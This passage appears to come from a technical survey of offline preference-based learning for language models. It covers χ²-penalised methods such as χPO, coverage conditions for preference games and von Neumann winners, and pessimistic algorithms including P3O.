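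Zhan and colleagues also consider feedback on single actions, where evaluators compare two actions by how well things would go if the learner acted optimally afterwards. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits. Across the pairs, one side must cover that policy's actions and the other must cover all actions, which developers can arrange when they collect the data. The slope of the link function matters only over the range of these action comparisons, which can be much narrower than the range of total rewards. But the evaluator has to foresee the consequences of each action, which is difficult early in a long task.

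### A χ² penalty as pessimism

Finding the worst surviving reward is computationally hard in general, so language model developers usually use a KL penalty instead. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty is too weak to provide pessimism and replace it with one based on the χ² divergence. They consider single responses and assume that both responses in each pair come from the same policy, μ.

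A short calculation shows why their penalty works. Let s be the typical size of the fitted reward's error on responses from μ, after removing the constant that comparisons can't determine. For another policy π, the average error is a sum over responses of

μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × error(y).

This is at most s√C by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where C is the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses drawn from π. C is the χ² divergence of π from μ, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The penalty therefore measures how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves away from the data.

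Now suppose the learner maximises fitted reward minus βC.

- For any positive β, s√C is at most βC + s²/(4β). The penalised score of a policy can therefore exceed its true value by at most s²/(4β), however far it is from the data.
- The learned policy's score is at least as high as the target's. Its loss is therefore at most s√C + βC + s²/(4β), where C now belongs to the target.
- Setting β = s/(2√C) makes this 2s√C. Since s shrinks as 1/√N, the loss shrinks as √(C/N).

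The KL divergence doesn't track the possible error in this way. The table shows what happens if a policy always gives one particular response.

| Probability of the response in the data | Error multiplier √C | χ² penalty (C) | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

Between the last two rows, the possible error grows about 32-fold while the KL penalty only doubles. A KL penalty strong enough to protect against very rare responses would also prevent useful changes among common ones. Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO does badly at every penalty strength, because the penalty is always either too weak or too strong.

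Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO treats β ln(π(y)/μ(y)) as the reward of each response while it fits the policy to the comparisons. χPO uses

β × (π(y)/μ(y) + ln(π(y)/μ(y)))

and limits the difference between two such rewards to at most 2R_max, where R_max is the largest true reward. If R_max/β is 10, the best policy under a KL penalty may make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as in the data. With the new penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant.

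Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the loss relative to every target policy is at most about

R_max e^(2R_max) × √(C ln(|R|/δ)/N).

This bound assumes that the policies come from a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. The right β depends on unknown quantities, including how well the data cover good policies. If developers choose β without knowing these quantities, the bound grows with C instead of √C.

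The exponential factor is the main weakness. For R_max = 5, it multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 485 million. Huang and colleagues call this exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. SE-POPO avoids it online by using improving comparators, which a fixed dataset can't provide.

### When the penalty is part of the goal

Huang and colleagues measure loss in the true reward and use the penalty only in their method. Other work counts the KL penalty as part of the objective, which makes the problem easier. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes a pessimistic method whose loss then shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N, and a lower bound that shrinks at the same rate.

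Pessimism may not be necessary for this objective. Wu and colleagues showed that a greedy learner, which uses its fitted Bradley–Terry reward without adjustment, also achieves the 1/N rate offline. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), earlier guarantees without pessimism either required the data to cover every policy or contained a factor exponential in the inverse of the penalty strength. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proved the faster rate for a multi-step algorithm that uses numerical rewards and no pessimism. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is needed at large temperatures, where the penalty is strong.

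### Using existing offline algorithms

Pessimistic algorithms for numerical rewards already exist, so developers might prefer to convert a preference dataset to numerical rewards rather than change the algorithm. Xu and colleagues do this by assigning a reward of +1 to every step of the preferred trajectory and −1 to every step of the other. Any offline algorithm can then train on the result.

When each trajectory appears only once, the method's labels provably fit the recorded choices at least as well as any other labels between −1 and 1. This holds for every increasing link function, so the method can be used without knowing the link. If the same step appears in several trajectories, its label is the average across them. For example, a one-step response that wins 80% of its comparisons gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is its win rate rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

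In longer tasks the labels are cruder, because every step gets credit for the whole trajectory. A poor action can get a high average label if it usually appears alongside good ones. With program-generated preferences on D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, the method still matched the same algorithm trained on the true rewards in many cases, and it beat recent methods designed for preferences in most cases. Xu and colleagues explain how their labels relate to reward modelling, but they don't prove a bound on the loss.

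Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the guarantee and make the worst-case search practical. Their algorithm, APPO, is a game between a policy and a reward model. In its basic form, each round has two steps:

1. The reward model changes to reduce the current policy's advantage over the data policy, but pays a penalty for moving away from the maximum-likelihood fit.
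2. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimated value, by the same exponential update that no-regret learners use in self-play.

The output is the average policy, as in the earlier games. But the opponent here is a pessimistic estimate of the reward, so the game addresses uncertainty about one hidden reward rather than circular preferences.

The penalty in step 1 is the average change in the reward difference between two trajectories from the data. Kang and Oh rejected the more obvious choice, the loss of likelihood, because it didn't lead to a guarantee in their game. Their penalty also needs no preference labels, so developers can calculate it on extra unlabeled trajectories. The full algorithm replaces the reward model in step 1 with a value function and learns the transitions from the data. Kang and Oh prove a sample bound under trajectory coverage like Zhan and colleagues',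 and report results comparable to the best existing methods on continuous control tasks.

### The data policy as a fixed opponent

All of these guarantees assume a hidden reward. With general preferences, the dataset can still provide a reward in the form of the win rate against the data policy μ.

Suppose both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. Keep the first response, y, together with a label that is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Then discard the second response, y′. Because y′ is a random draw from μ, each label is an unbiased sample of the win-rate reward r_μ(y), just as in the online version. The N labelled responses form an ordinary offline dataset, with actions from μ and noisy numerical rewards. One-step guarantees for pessimistic learning apply directly and give

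M(π*, μ) − M(π̂, μ) ≤ about √(C/N),

up to logarithmic factors, where π̂ is the learned policy. Preferences may be circular, and the bound contains neither a link function nor an exponential factor.

The χ² argument also works for large sets of responses. The learner fits the win rates by least squares over a set of candidate functions that includes r_μ. The typical error s then shrinks as 1/√N, with no need to invert a link function, and the loss is again at most 2s√C.

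Independence matters here because if developers choose the second response to suit the first, different responses are compared against different alternatives. A good response paired only with better ones can then get a lower average label than a poor response paired only with worse ones.

In multi-step tasks, coverage at each step is enough if evaluators judge only the final state. It may not be enough if they judge whole trajectories, because the recorded comparisons can all be ties, as in the earlier example with left and right turns.

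The exponential factor is missing partly because ε is measured in win rate rather than hidden reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, advantages of 5 and 6 in hidden reward give almost the same win rate. A learner that must tell them apart needs ε of about 0.004, which makes 1/ε² about 56,000.

With circular preferences, the target itself can be poor. In the running example, suppose μ gives A and B with probability 0.1 each and C with probability 0.8. The win-rate rewards are 0.45 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.49 for C, so the best response to μ is always to give B. This target has C = 10. By a standard bound for averages of labels between 0 and 1, about 3,800 comparisons with B as the first response, or about 38,000 comparisons in total, guarantee a win rate within 5 percentage points of the best with 95% confidence.

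A learner that succeeds completely chooses B, which beats μ 63% of the time. But A beats B 80% of the time, so the worst-case win rate falls from 37% for μ to 20% for the learned policy, and the duality gap rises from 0.26 to 0.60. More data would make the learner more certain to choose B, and pessimism doesn't help because the estimated win rates against μ are accurate.

The dataset contains evidence against this choice. About 2% of its pairs, roughly 770, compare A with B, and A wins most of them. The reduction loses that evidence when it discards the identity of the second response.

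## Why covering the best policy is not enough in a preference game

A learner that keeps both responses from each comparison can estimate the preference function itself and look for a von Neumann winner. If the preferences come from a hidden reward, a pessimistic learner needs data only on its target policy. A preference game requires more data, because a policy is an equilibrium only if no other policy beats it, and the dataset may leave out policies that would beat it.

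### Two games that fit the same data

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses two small games to show the problem. In each, a row player picks a₁ or a₂ and wants a high payoff, while a column player picks b₁ or b₂ and wants a low one. The two payoff matrices differ in a single entry.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

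The dataset never contains (a₂, b₁) and contains the other three pairs in equal proportions. In game 1 the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). A row player who switches to a₂ gets 0 instead of 0.25, and a column player who switches to b₂ raises the payoff to 0.5. In game 2 the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). In both games, the equilibrium pair makes up a third of the data, so single-policy coverage holds with C = 3.

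The learner can't tell which game is being played, however much data of this kind it gets. Suppose it picks a₂ with probability p for the row player and b₂ with probability q for the column player. Its duality gap is at least (p + q)/4 in game 1 and at least 1/2 − (p + q)/4 in game 2. These bounds add up to 1/2, so the gap is at least 1/4 in one of the games. Choosing each player's action with a fair coin gives a gap of exactly 1/4 in both.

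Ordinary pessimism assumes the worst about the missing entry, but the worst value depends on the player, because a payoff of 0 is bad for the row player and good for the column player. If each player is pessimistic on its own behalf, the row player picks a₁ and the column player picks b₂. That pair has a gap of 0.5 in both games, which is larger than the gap when both players choose by coin flip.

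### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du's condition for avoiding this is unilateral coverage, which requires data on every pairing of an equilibrium policy with an arbitrary opponent. The coefficient C_uni is the largest ratio of how often such a pairing arises to how often it appears in the data. If there are several equilibria, C_uni is the smallest of their coefficients.

In a preference game, both players can use the same equilibrium policy π*, and a comparison of y with y′ is also a comparison of y′ with y. If π* always gives the same response out of 50, unilateral coverage requires data on 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs. If π* mixes three responses, it requires data on 144 pairs. In the running example, the von Neumann winner uses A, B and C, so the dataset must contain all three pairs.

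The saving is smaller for ordinary preference data, in which both responses are drawn independently from one policy. If the data compares the winner's response with every other response, the policy must give every response some probability, so every pair eventually appears and pairs differ only in frequency. Suppose the policy gives the winner's response half of the time and two other responses 1% of the time each. The winner's response then appears with each of the other two in 1% of comparisons, while those two appear together in only 0.02%.

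Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, that C_uni is at least as large as the number of actions available to either player. The opponent may choose any action, and the frequencies of all the resulting action pairs in the data can't add up to more than 1, so some pair must be rare when there are many actions. For a language model's 100-token responses, C_uni is at least about 10⁴⁷⁰, whereas the single-policy coefficient can be as small as 1.

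The condition is therefore useful for language models only if results on some responses are informative about others. In *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) study games whose payoffs and transitions are linear in known features, and measure how much uncertainty the data leave about the features of each pairing. They independently reach the same conclusion: data on the equilibrium pair alone are not enough, but data on its unilateral deviations are. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar feature-based condition for preference data with several agents.

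### What "minimal" means, and how much data is enough

Cui and Du call unilateral coverage a minimal condition. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25 on datasets that lack only the equilibrium's pairing with one deterministic policy. They add that other minimal conditions may exist, since some conditions are neither stronger nor weaker than this one.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a dataset without unilateral coverage can still be enough to identify a von Neumann winner. Suppose we add a response D to the running example that always loses to A and C, and the dataset has no comparisons between B and D. The original von Neumann winner picks A or C five times in six, so it beats D at least 83% of the time, regardless of how often B beats D. It is therefore still a von Neumann winner, and the dataset is enough to show this without the missing comparison.

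*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) argues that the condition is circular, because a developer must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient to find it. Single-policy coverage has a similar problem, but the problem does less harm when preferences come from a hidden reward, because a pessimistic learner still does nearly as well as the best policy the data cover. In a game without further structure, a policy's worst-case win rate remains uncertain as long as any strong reply to it might be missing from the data.

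When unilateral coverage does hold, pessimism works. Cui and Du's algorithm keeps a low estimate of the payoffs for the row player and a high estimate for the column player, with margins that shrink as observations accumulate. Working backwards from the last step, it solves a small game in each state for each estimate. It then takes the row player's policy from the low estimate and the column player's from the high one. With N trajectories, the duality gap is at most about

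√(C_uni |S| |A| |B| H³/N),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions for the two players. The dependence on C_uni, |S| and H matches a lower bound for single-player problems, but Cui and Du left open whether the factor |A||B| was necessary. It arises because an equilibrium may have to randomise. In turn-based games, which always have a deterministic equilibrium, their bound doesn't contain it.

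Yan and colleagues replaced |A||B| with |A| + |B| for games that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards, and proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If each player has 50 actions, the factor falls from 2,500 to 100.

### Symmetry leaves the gap open

The payoffs in Cui and Du's games break the sum rule, so neither game is a preference game. In a preference game, the learner also knows in advance that every response wins half the time against itself and that the value of the game is one half. But neither fact determines how two different responses compare.

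Suppose evaluators have compared y₁ with y₂ and y₃ with y₂ so often that the learner knows M(y₁, y₂) = 0.8 and M(y₃, y₂) = 0.6. Nobody has compared y₁ with y₃. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of y₁ against y₃ are the odds of y₁ against y₂ divided by the odds of y₃ against y₂:

(0.8/0.2) / (0.6/0.4) = 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67,

so M(y₁, y₃) is 2.67/3.67, or about 0.727. The best choice is then always y₁. A general preference function may have any value for this pair. If y₁ always beats y₃, the von Neumann winner is y₁, and if y₃ always beats y₁, it is y₃.

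Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities with which the learner's policy gives the three responses. The strongest reply is y₁ if y₁ always beats y₃, and y₃ if y₃ always beats y₁. These replies win with probabilities

- W₁ = 0.5p₁ + 0.8p₂ + p₃ and
- W₃ = p₁ + 0.6p₂ + 0.5p₃.

Now take the weighted average with weights 4/7 and 3/7:

(4/7)W₁ + (3/7)W₃ = (5/7)p₁ + (5/7)p₂ + (5.5/7)p₃ ≥ 5/7.

The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so W₁ or W₃ is at least 5/7. Whatever policy the learner chooses, some response beats it at least 71% of the time in one of the two extreme cases. The duality gap in that case is at least 3/7, or about 0.43.

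| Policy | Strongest reply's chance if y₁ always beats y₃ | Strongest reply's chance if y₃ always beats y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| always y₁ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| always y₂ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| always y₃ | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| y₁ or y₃, equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| y₁ with probability 2/7, y₂ with 5/7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The best hedge gives y₂ most of the time. Although y₂ loses to both of the others, its losses are known and limited.

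With a scalar reward, knowing how y₁ and y₃ each compare with y₂ is enough to work out how they compare with each other. This inference fails for a general preference function, because its value for each pair is unrelated to its values for other pairs.

Strong stochastic transitivity is enough to make the choice here, without the full Bradley–Terry model. If y₃ beat y₁ more than half the time, it would also have to beat y₂ at least as often as y₁ does, which is 80% of the time. But y₃ beats y₂ only 60% of the time, so y₁ must win at least half of its comparisons with y₃. The learner can therefore safely choose y₁ without knowing any link function.

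But the data don't support either assumption. Two comparisons that share one response don't form a loop, so a Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly whatever the missing probability is. If y₃ actually beats y₁ 80% of the time, a learner that relies on the model will confidently choose the wrong response.

### Pessimism about the preference function

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism directly to the preference function, in the game that penalises both players for moving away from a reference policy. The method follows Zhan and colleagues' approach to hidden rewards, but replaces the candidate rewards with a finite set of candidate preference functions. The learner keeps every candidate that nearly agrees with the maximum-likelihood fit on the recorded pairs.

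In a preference game, the learner must also search for an opponent. For each policy, it finds the opponent and surviving candidate that give the policy its lowest penalty-adjusted win rate. It then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. If there were no penalties and the missing pair could take any value, it would choose the hedge between y₁ and y₂ from the table, which wins at least 2/7 of its comparisons against any opponent.

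The proof compares the learned policy π̂ with the equilibrium policy π*. Let M now include the penalties, and let L(π, π′) be the lowest score of π against an opponent π′ under any surviving candidate. Let ν be the opponent that minimises L(π*, ·), ν̂ the opponent that minimises L(π̂, ·), and ω the true strongest reply to π̂.

1. M(π*, π*) ≤ M(π*, ν), because no opponent can push an equilibrium policy below its equilibrium value.
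2. M(π*, ν) = L(π*, ν) + e, where e is the amount by which pessimism underestimates π* against ν.
3. L(π*, ν) ≤ L(π̂, ν̂), because π̂ has the highest worst-case score.
4. L(π̂, ν̂) ≤ L(π̂, ω), because ν̂ is the worst opponent for π̂ under L.
5. L(π̂, ω) ≤ M(π̂, ω), because the true preference function is among the survivors.

Combining these gives M(π*, π*) − M(π̂, ω) ≤ e. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) restates the proof and describes the whole loss as reducing to a single statistical term. Errors about the learned policy do not appear in the bound, just as with a hidden reward. But e depends on ν, the opponent that looks strongest against π* given what the data leave uncertain. That opponent isn't known in advance, so the general guarantee needs data on π* against every possible opponent.

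With high probability, the loss is at most

4 √(2C ln(|M|/δ)/N),

where |M| is the number of candidates. Here C compares a candidate's squared disagreement with the fitted function on π* against some opponent with its average squared disagreement on the recorded pairs, and takes the largest such ratio over all opponents and candidates. In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, C is infinite if the candidates include different values for the missing pair, because they can disagree there while agreeing on all the data.

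Ye and colleagues also prove a version that requires slightly less coverage. The dataset can cover π* against another opponent instead of ν, as long as that opponent appears nearly as strong against π*. The bound then includes the difference between the two opponents.

They doubt that even this is realistic for language models. They cite an earlier RLHF experiment in which the trained model's responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the original model. In their own test, the KL divergence between Gemma 7B, which generated the responses, and the smaller model they wanted to train was 456. They conclude that C probably becomes extremely large in practice and that developers should collect new comparisons during training.

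These figures measure changes in the probabilities of responses, but C also depends on how much the candidate functions can disagree. A trained preference model reads both texts and, unlike an unrestricted table, can apply what it learned from one pair to another. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model on the same comparisons, which included little mathematics or code. The general model was more accurate on reasoning questions, by 80.7% to 74.2% with Gemma 2B and by 94.8% to 87.8% with Llama 3 8B. In the other categories, the two differed by less than two percentage points. General preference models can evidently generalise beyond their training pairs, but average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't rule out large errors on the pairs that a strong opponent would exploit.

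### Self-play on an estimated preference function

A developer might skip the search over candidates, fit one preference function M̂ to the data, and run the adversarial-reward reduction on it. Self-play then needs no further human comparisons, because M̂ supplies the result of every match. The regret bound still holds, but it concerns the rewards the learner receives, so it shows only that the average policy π̄ is hard to beat under M̂.

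For any reply π, the error in its win rate is

M(π, π̄) − M̂(π, π̄) = the average over rounds t of M(π, πₜ) − M̂(π, πₜ),

where πₜ is the learner's policy in round t. The regret bound does nothing to limit this error. To guarantee a small true gap, this argument needs M̂ to be accurate for every strong reply against the policies that self-play visits along the way, and neither side of such a pairing has to be an equilibrium policy.

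Self-play can fail even when the fitted preference function is accurate on every pairing that involves the equilibrium policy. Suppose response E ties with F and beats G 80% of the time, so always giving E is a von Neumann winner. The data cover both pairs but never compare F with G. The fitted function predicts that F always beats G, when in fact G always beats F. If self-play starts with equal probabilities, F's probability grows relative to E's in every round because F is predicted to do better against G. The learned policy ends up giving F at least half the time, and G beats that policy at least 60% of the time. More rounds don't help, because each one uses the same wrong prediction.

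Pessimism avoids this mistake by setting F's chance against G to its lowest possible value, zero. Always giving F then has a worst-case win rate of zero, while always giving E still has a worst-case win rate of 50%. A developer can also run the reduction on these pessimistic win rates, but it then takes two learners. The lowest estimates for F against G and for G against F are both zero, which breaks the sum rule that makes one learner sufficient. The second learner looks for the opponent that best exploits what the data leave uncertain.

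The need for accuracy beyond the equilibrium's pairings also depends on the objective having no penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, unilateral coverage is enough even without pessimism, although the equilibrium then gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce.

### A χ² penalty for general preferences

Huang and colleagues' χPO algorithm needs only single-policy coverage under the Bradley–Terry model, but they prove that no algorithm can succeed with only that coverage under general preferences. They could not use Cui and Du's games in the proof because those games break the sum rule, so they built a new example with four responses, a, b, c and d. Responses a, b and c all tie with one another, and the two possible preference functions differ only in how d compares with them.

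| d's chance of winning | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Case 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Always giving *a* is a von Neumann winner in case 1, and always giving *b* is one in case 2. If the data policy gives *a* and *b* each half the time, the single-policy coefficient is 2 in both cases. But every recorded comparison is between responses that tie, so the learner can't tell the cases apart even if it knows one of them is true.

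Huang and colleagues prove that the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the cases, or 1/16 in win probabilities, since they score preferences from −1 to 1. A direct calculation gives a stronger bound. If the learner's policy gives the four responses probabilities p_a, p_b, p_c and p_d, the gap is at least (p_b + p_d − p_c)/2 in case 1 and exactly p_a + p_c in case 2. These add up to (1 + p_a)/2, which is at least 1/2, so the gap is at least 1/4 in one of the cases, the same as in Cui and Du's example.

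Both a and b win half of their comparisons against the data policy, so a learner that maximizes only this win rate can choose either. The win rate doesn't reveal the problem with this choice, because the problem comes from d, which never appears in the data.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, iterative χPO, combines self-play with the χ² penalty:

1. Fit a preference function to the dataset by least squares, and start from the data policy.
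2. In each round, draw a response from the current policy and use each response's estimated preference over it as the reward.
3. Fit the next policy to these rewards by regression, with a penalty for leaving the data policy and another for moving far in one round.
4. After the last round, return the average policy.

Step 3 uses m extra pairs of responses from the data policy, but nobody has to compare them. Unlike Ye and colleagues' method, the algorithm never searches over a set of preference functions, so every step is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

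A preference function takes two responses, so its typical error on the data can grow by a factor of √(C₁C₂) when it compares responses from policies with coverage coefficients C₁ and C₂. If both coefficients are 10, the error can grow tenfold, compared with a factor of 3.2 for a reward model. The χ² penalty limits this growth for the pairings that self-play visits by controlling the coefficient of the learner's policies, which leaves only the coefficient of the opponent's reply uncontrolled.

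The theorem handles that reply with a trade-off. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the duality gap is at most

(advantage of distant replies) + C × (1/√N + V/√m)

for any C of at least 1, where V limits the size of the rewards implied by the policies. The first term is the difference between the win rate of the strongest reply to the learned policy and that of the strongest reply whose χ² divergence from the data policy is at most C. A larger C reduces this term but increases the other. The guarantee is therefore strong if some nearly strongest reply to the learned policy stays close to the data, even if many other policies don't.

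If every permitted policy has a divergence of at most C, the first term is zero, and the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε grows as C²/ε². The paper's discussion gives C/ε², but the bound on the gap is proportional to C, so doubling C quadruples the number of comparisons needed, just as halving ε does.

In the four-response example, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a learner that chooses b in case 1. The strongest reply to b is d, which has zero probability under the data policy. Its divergence is therefore infinite, and no finite C is large enough to include it.

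## Pessimism when the opponent can choose responses absent from the data

If a hidden reward generates the preferences, pessimism keeps a learner away from responses that the data don't cover. Suppose evaluators have compared y₁ with y₂ many times and y₁ has won nearly every time, but nobody has compared y₃ with any other response. Some of the reward functions that fit the data give y₃ a very low reward, so its worst case is poor. The learner knows that y₁ is better than the average response in the data, and chooses it.

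In a preference game, the same caution pushes the learner towards y₃. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a pessimistic policy can lose to a response that the data cover thoroughly.

### Half the weight on an unseen response

Let y₁ beat y₂ every time. All surviving preference functions agree on this, but y₃ may win against either of the others with any probability from 0 to 1. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the learner gives the three responses probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its lowest possible win rates are

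- 0.5p₁ against y₁, if y₁ always beats y₃
- p₁ + 0.5p₂ against y₂, if y₂ always beats y₃
- 0.5p₃ against y₃, if y₃ always beats both of the others.

Since p₁ + p₃ ≤ 1, the smaller of 0.5p₁ and 0.5p₃ is at most 0.25. The learner can guarantee 0.25 only by choosing y₁ and y₃ with probability 0.5 each. So half of the time, the pessimistic equilibrium produces a response that no evaluator has ever judged.

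More unseen responses make this worse. With 99 of them, the same calculation gives y₁ and the unseen responses a probability of 1% each. The model then produces unseen responses 99% of the time, and its guaranteed win rate is 0.5%. Preference data cover only a tiny part of what a language model could write, so unseen responses usually far outnumber those in the data.

Against the half-and-half policy, y₁ wins with probability

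0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × M(y₁, y₃) = 0.25 + 0.5 M(y₁, y₃).

If evaluators would always prefer y₁ to y₃, always giving y₁ beats the pessimistic policy 75% of the time. Always giving y₁ wins more than half the time whenever y₁ beats y₃ more than half the time. The paper's formula for this win rate has 0.5 where it should have 0.25, which would mean that y₁ wins at least half the time even if y₃ always beats it.

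The hedge is still the right solution to the problem as posed, because if y₃ always beats y₁, a policy that always gives y₁ has a worst-case win rate of zero. The trouble comes from requiring protection against every possible response, including those the data contain no information about.

### Limiting the opponent to covered policies

Gupta and colleagues address this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, the opponent may then use only y₁ and y₂. The learner's guarantee becomes the smaller of 0.5p₁ and p₁ + 0.5p₂, which is highest when the learner always gives y₁. It then wins at least half the time against any permitted opponent. The learner may still use y₃, but doing so would lower its guarantee.

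For larger problems, they define a covered set of policies with a coverage parameter C. For any two policies π and π′ in the set, and any two surviving preference functions M₁ and M₂,

average of (M₁(y, y′) − M₂(y, y′))² ≤ C × the same average over pairs from the data policy,

where y comes from π and y′ from π′ on the left-hand side. If the surviving functions nearly agree on the data, they must also nearly agree on any match between covered policies. Because the condition concerns pairs of policies, more than one set can satisfy it. A concrete choice is every policy that makes no response more than √C times as likely as the data policy does. With C = 100, that allows a tenfold increase. If the preference functions are linear in shared features, the set can be much larger.

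The learner chooses its policy π̂ as in Ye and colleagues' method, except that only covered opponents count. Gupta and colleagues prove that for every covered policy π,

M(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε),

where ε bounds the average absolute difference between two surviving functions on pairs from the data policy. For the proof, let L(π) be the lowest win rate of π against any covered opponent under any surviving function. Let π° be the von Neumann winner of the true game in which both players must use covered policies.

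1. L(π̂) ≥ L(π°), because the learner could have chosen π°.
2. L(π°) is the win rate of π° against some covered opponent ν under some surviving function M′. Under the true function M, π° wins at least half of its comparisons with ν.
3. Both π° and ν belong to the covered set, so M′ and M disagree about this match by at most √(CD), where D is their average squared difference on the data. Hence L(π°) ≥ 1/2 − √(CD).
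4. The true function is among the survivors, so M(π̂, π) ≥ L(π̂) for every covered π.

Together these steps give M(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − √(CD). Differences between probabilities are at most 1, so D is at most ε, and the shortfall from 1/2 is at most half what the published bound allows. The bound with D can be much stronger. If the surviving functions differ by one percentage point on every pair and C = 4, the published bound guarantees a win rate of 10%, while the bound with D guarantees 48%. Under the usual analysis of maximum likelihood, D shrinks as 1/N, so the shortfall shrinks as √(C/N), the same rate as for rewards.

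### What the restriction recovers and gives up

When preferences come from a hidden reward, pessimism guarantees a policy that does nearly as well as any covered policy. For general preferences, the restricted game gives the analogous guarantee that the policy rarely loses to any covered policy. This guarantee doesn't require unilateral coverage, which no policy satisfies in the example with y₃.

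Neither guarantee covers rivals outside the data, but this gap matters more in a game. With a scalar reward, a response with a higher reward does better against every rival, seen or unseen. With general preferences, the best policy among those the data covers may do well or badly against the rest.

Suppose the dataset for the running example compares only A with B, and A wins 80% of the time. Restricted pessimism always gives A, while unrestricted pessimism splits its responses evenly between A and the unseen C. How good C really is determines which policy has the better worst case.

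| Truth about C | Worst case for always A | Worst case for half A, half C |
|---|---|---|
| loses to A and B every time | 50% | 25% |
| beats A 60% of the time, loses to B 70% of the time | 40% | 45% |
| beats A and B every time | 0% | 25% |

The middle row is the running example, where the unrestricted hedge happens to be better. For a language model, most unseen strings are bad responses, which favours the restriction. But the goal of training is to find good responses, and some of those may be unseen too.

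Gupta and colleagues' experiments with three responses show a similar trade-off. A version of the restricted method consistently did well when the rarely sampled response was poor, especially at very low sampling rates. When it was good, a method without pessimism could do well with only a few comparisons involving it.

### Why one learner no longer suffices

Pessimistic win rates break the sum rule, so self-play on them needs two learners.

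In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, suppose both players start by choosing each response a third of the time. The learner's pessimistic win rates are 0.5 for y₁ and 0.17 for each of the others, so it moves towards y₁. The opponent receives one minus the learner's result, which makes its estimates optimistic. Its estimated win rates are 0.83 for y₁ and y₃ and 0.5 for y₂, so it moves towards y₁ and y₃ equally. The two policies differ after a single update, so one policy can't be used for both players.

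Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O, uses a slowly moving average of the learner's past policies as the opponent, rather than training a separate one. Developers can mix this average with the data policy. P3O also updates the preference model in small steps that lower the learner's win rate, with a penalty for departing from the model's original fit on pairs from the data. The algorithm maximises an upper bound on the pessimistic objective, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

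They tested P3O on summarising posts with a 770-million-parameter model and on answering helpfully with an 8-billion-parameter one, using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. On summaries, P3O beat the initial model more often than DPO, standard reinforcement learning on a fitted reward, or self-play without pessimism did. Its quality held up with longer training, while DPO's declined. On helpfulness, self-play without pessimism had a win rate similar to P3O's, but its responses were 40% to 50% longer and more than half were lists. P3O did much better when the judge also valued brevity. The researchers left out the extra restriction on the opponent because the initial model was already similar to the data policy, so the results support pessimism in general more than the restriction.

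### Fast rates without pessimism

Work from 2026 drops pessimism altogether. Zhang and colleagues fit a preference function M̂ by least squares, take its estimates at face value and compute the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of strength τ. In that penalised game, the duality gap is at most about

(1/τ + 1/τ³) × C_uni ln(|M|/δ)/N,

where C_uni is a coefficient for unilateral coverage and |M| is again the number of candidate functions. The gap shrinks as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for Ye and colleagues' pessimistic method.

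One reason is that the penalty makes best replies change smoothly. Each best reply is a softmax, the same exponential form as IPO's best policy. If a player's estimated win rates are off by at most s, the reply based on them loses at most s²/(2τ) in penalised score. With τ = 0.1, an error of one percentage point lowers the score by at most 0.05 points. Without a penalty, the same error can make the player switch to a response that is two points worse.

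In a game, errors also change the opponent's policy, so the proof has to show that the learned equilibrium π̂ stays close to the true one, π*. Skew symmetry helps here, meaning that if we subtract 1/2 from every win probability, swapping the two responses only flips the sign. For a preference game, let v(y) = π̂(y) − π*(y), let d be the sum of the absolute values of v, and let s now be the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against π*.

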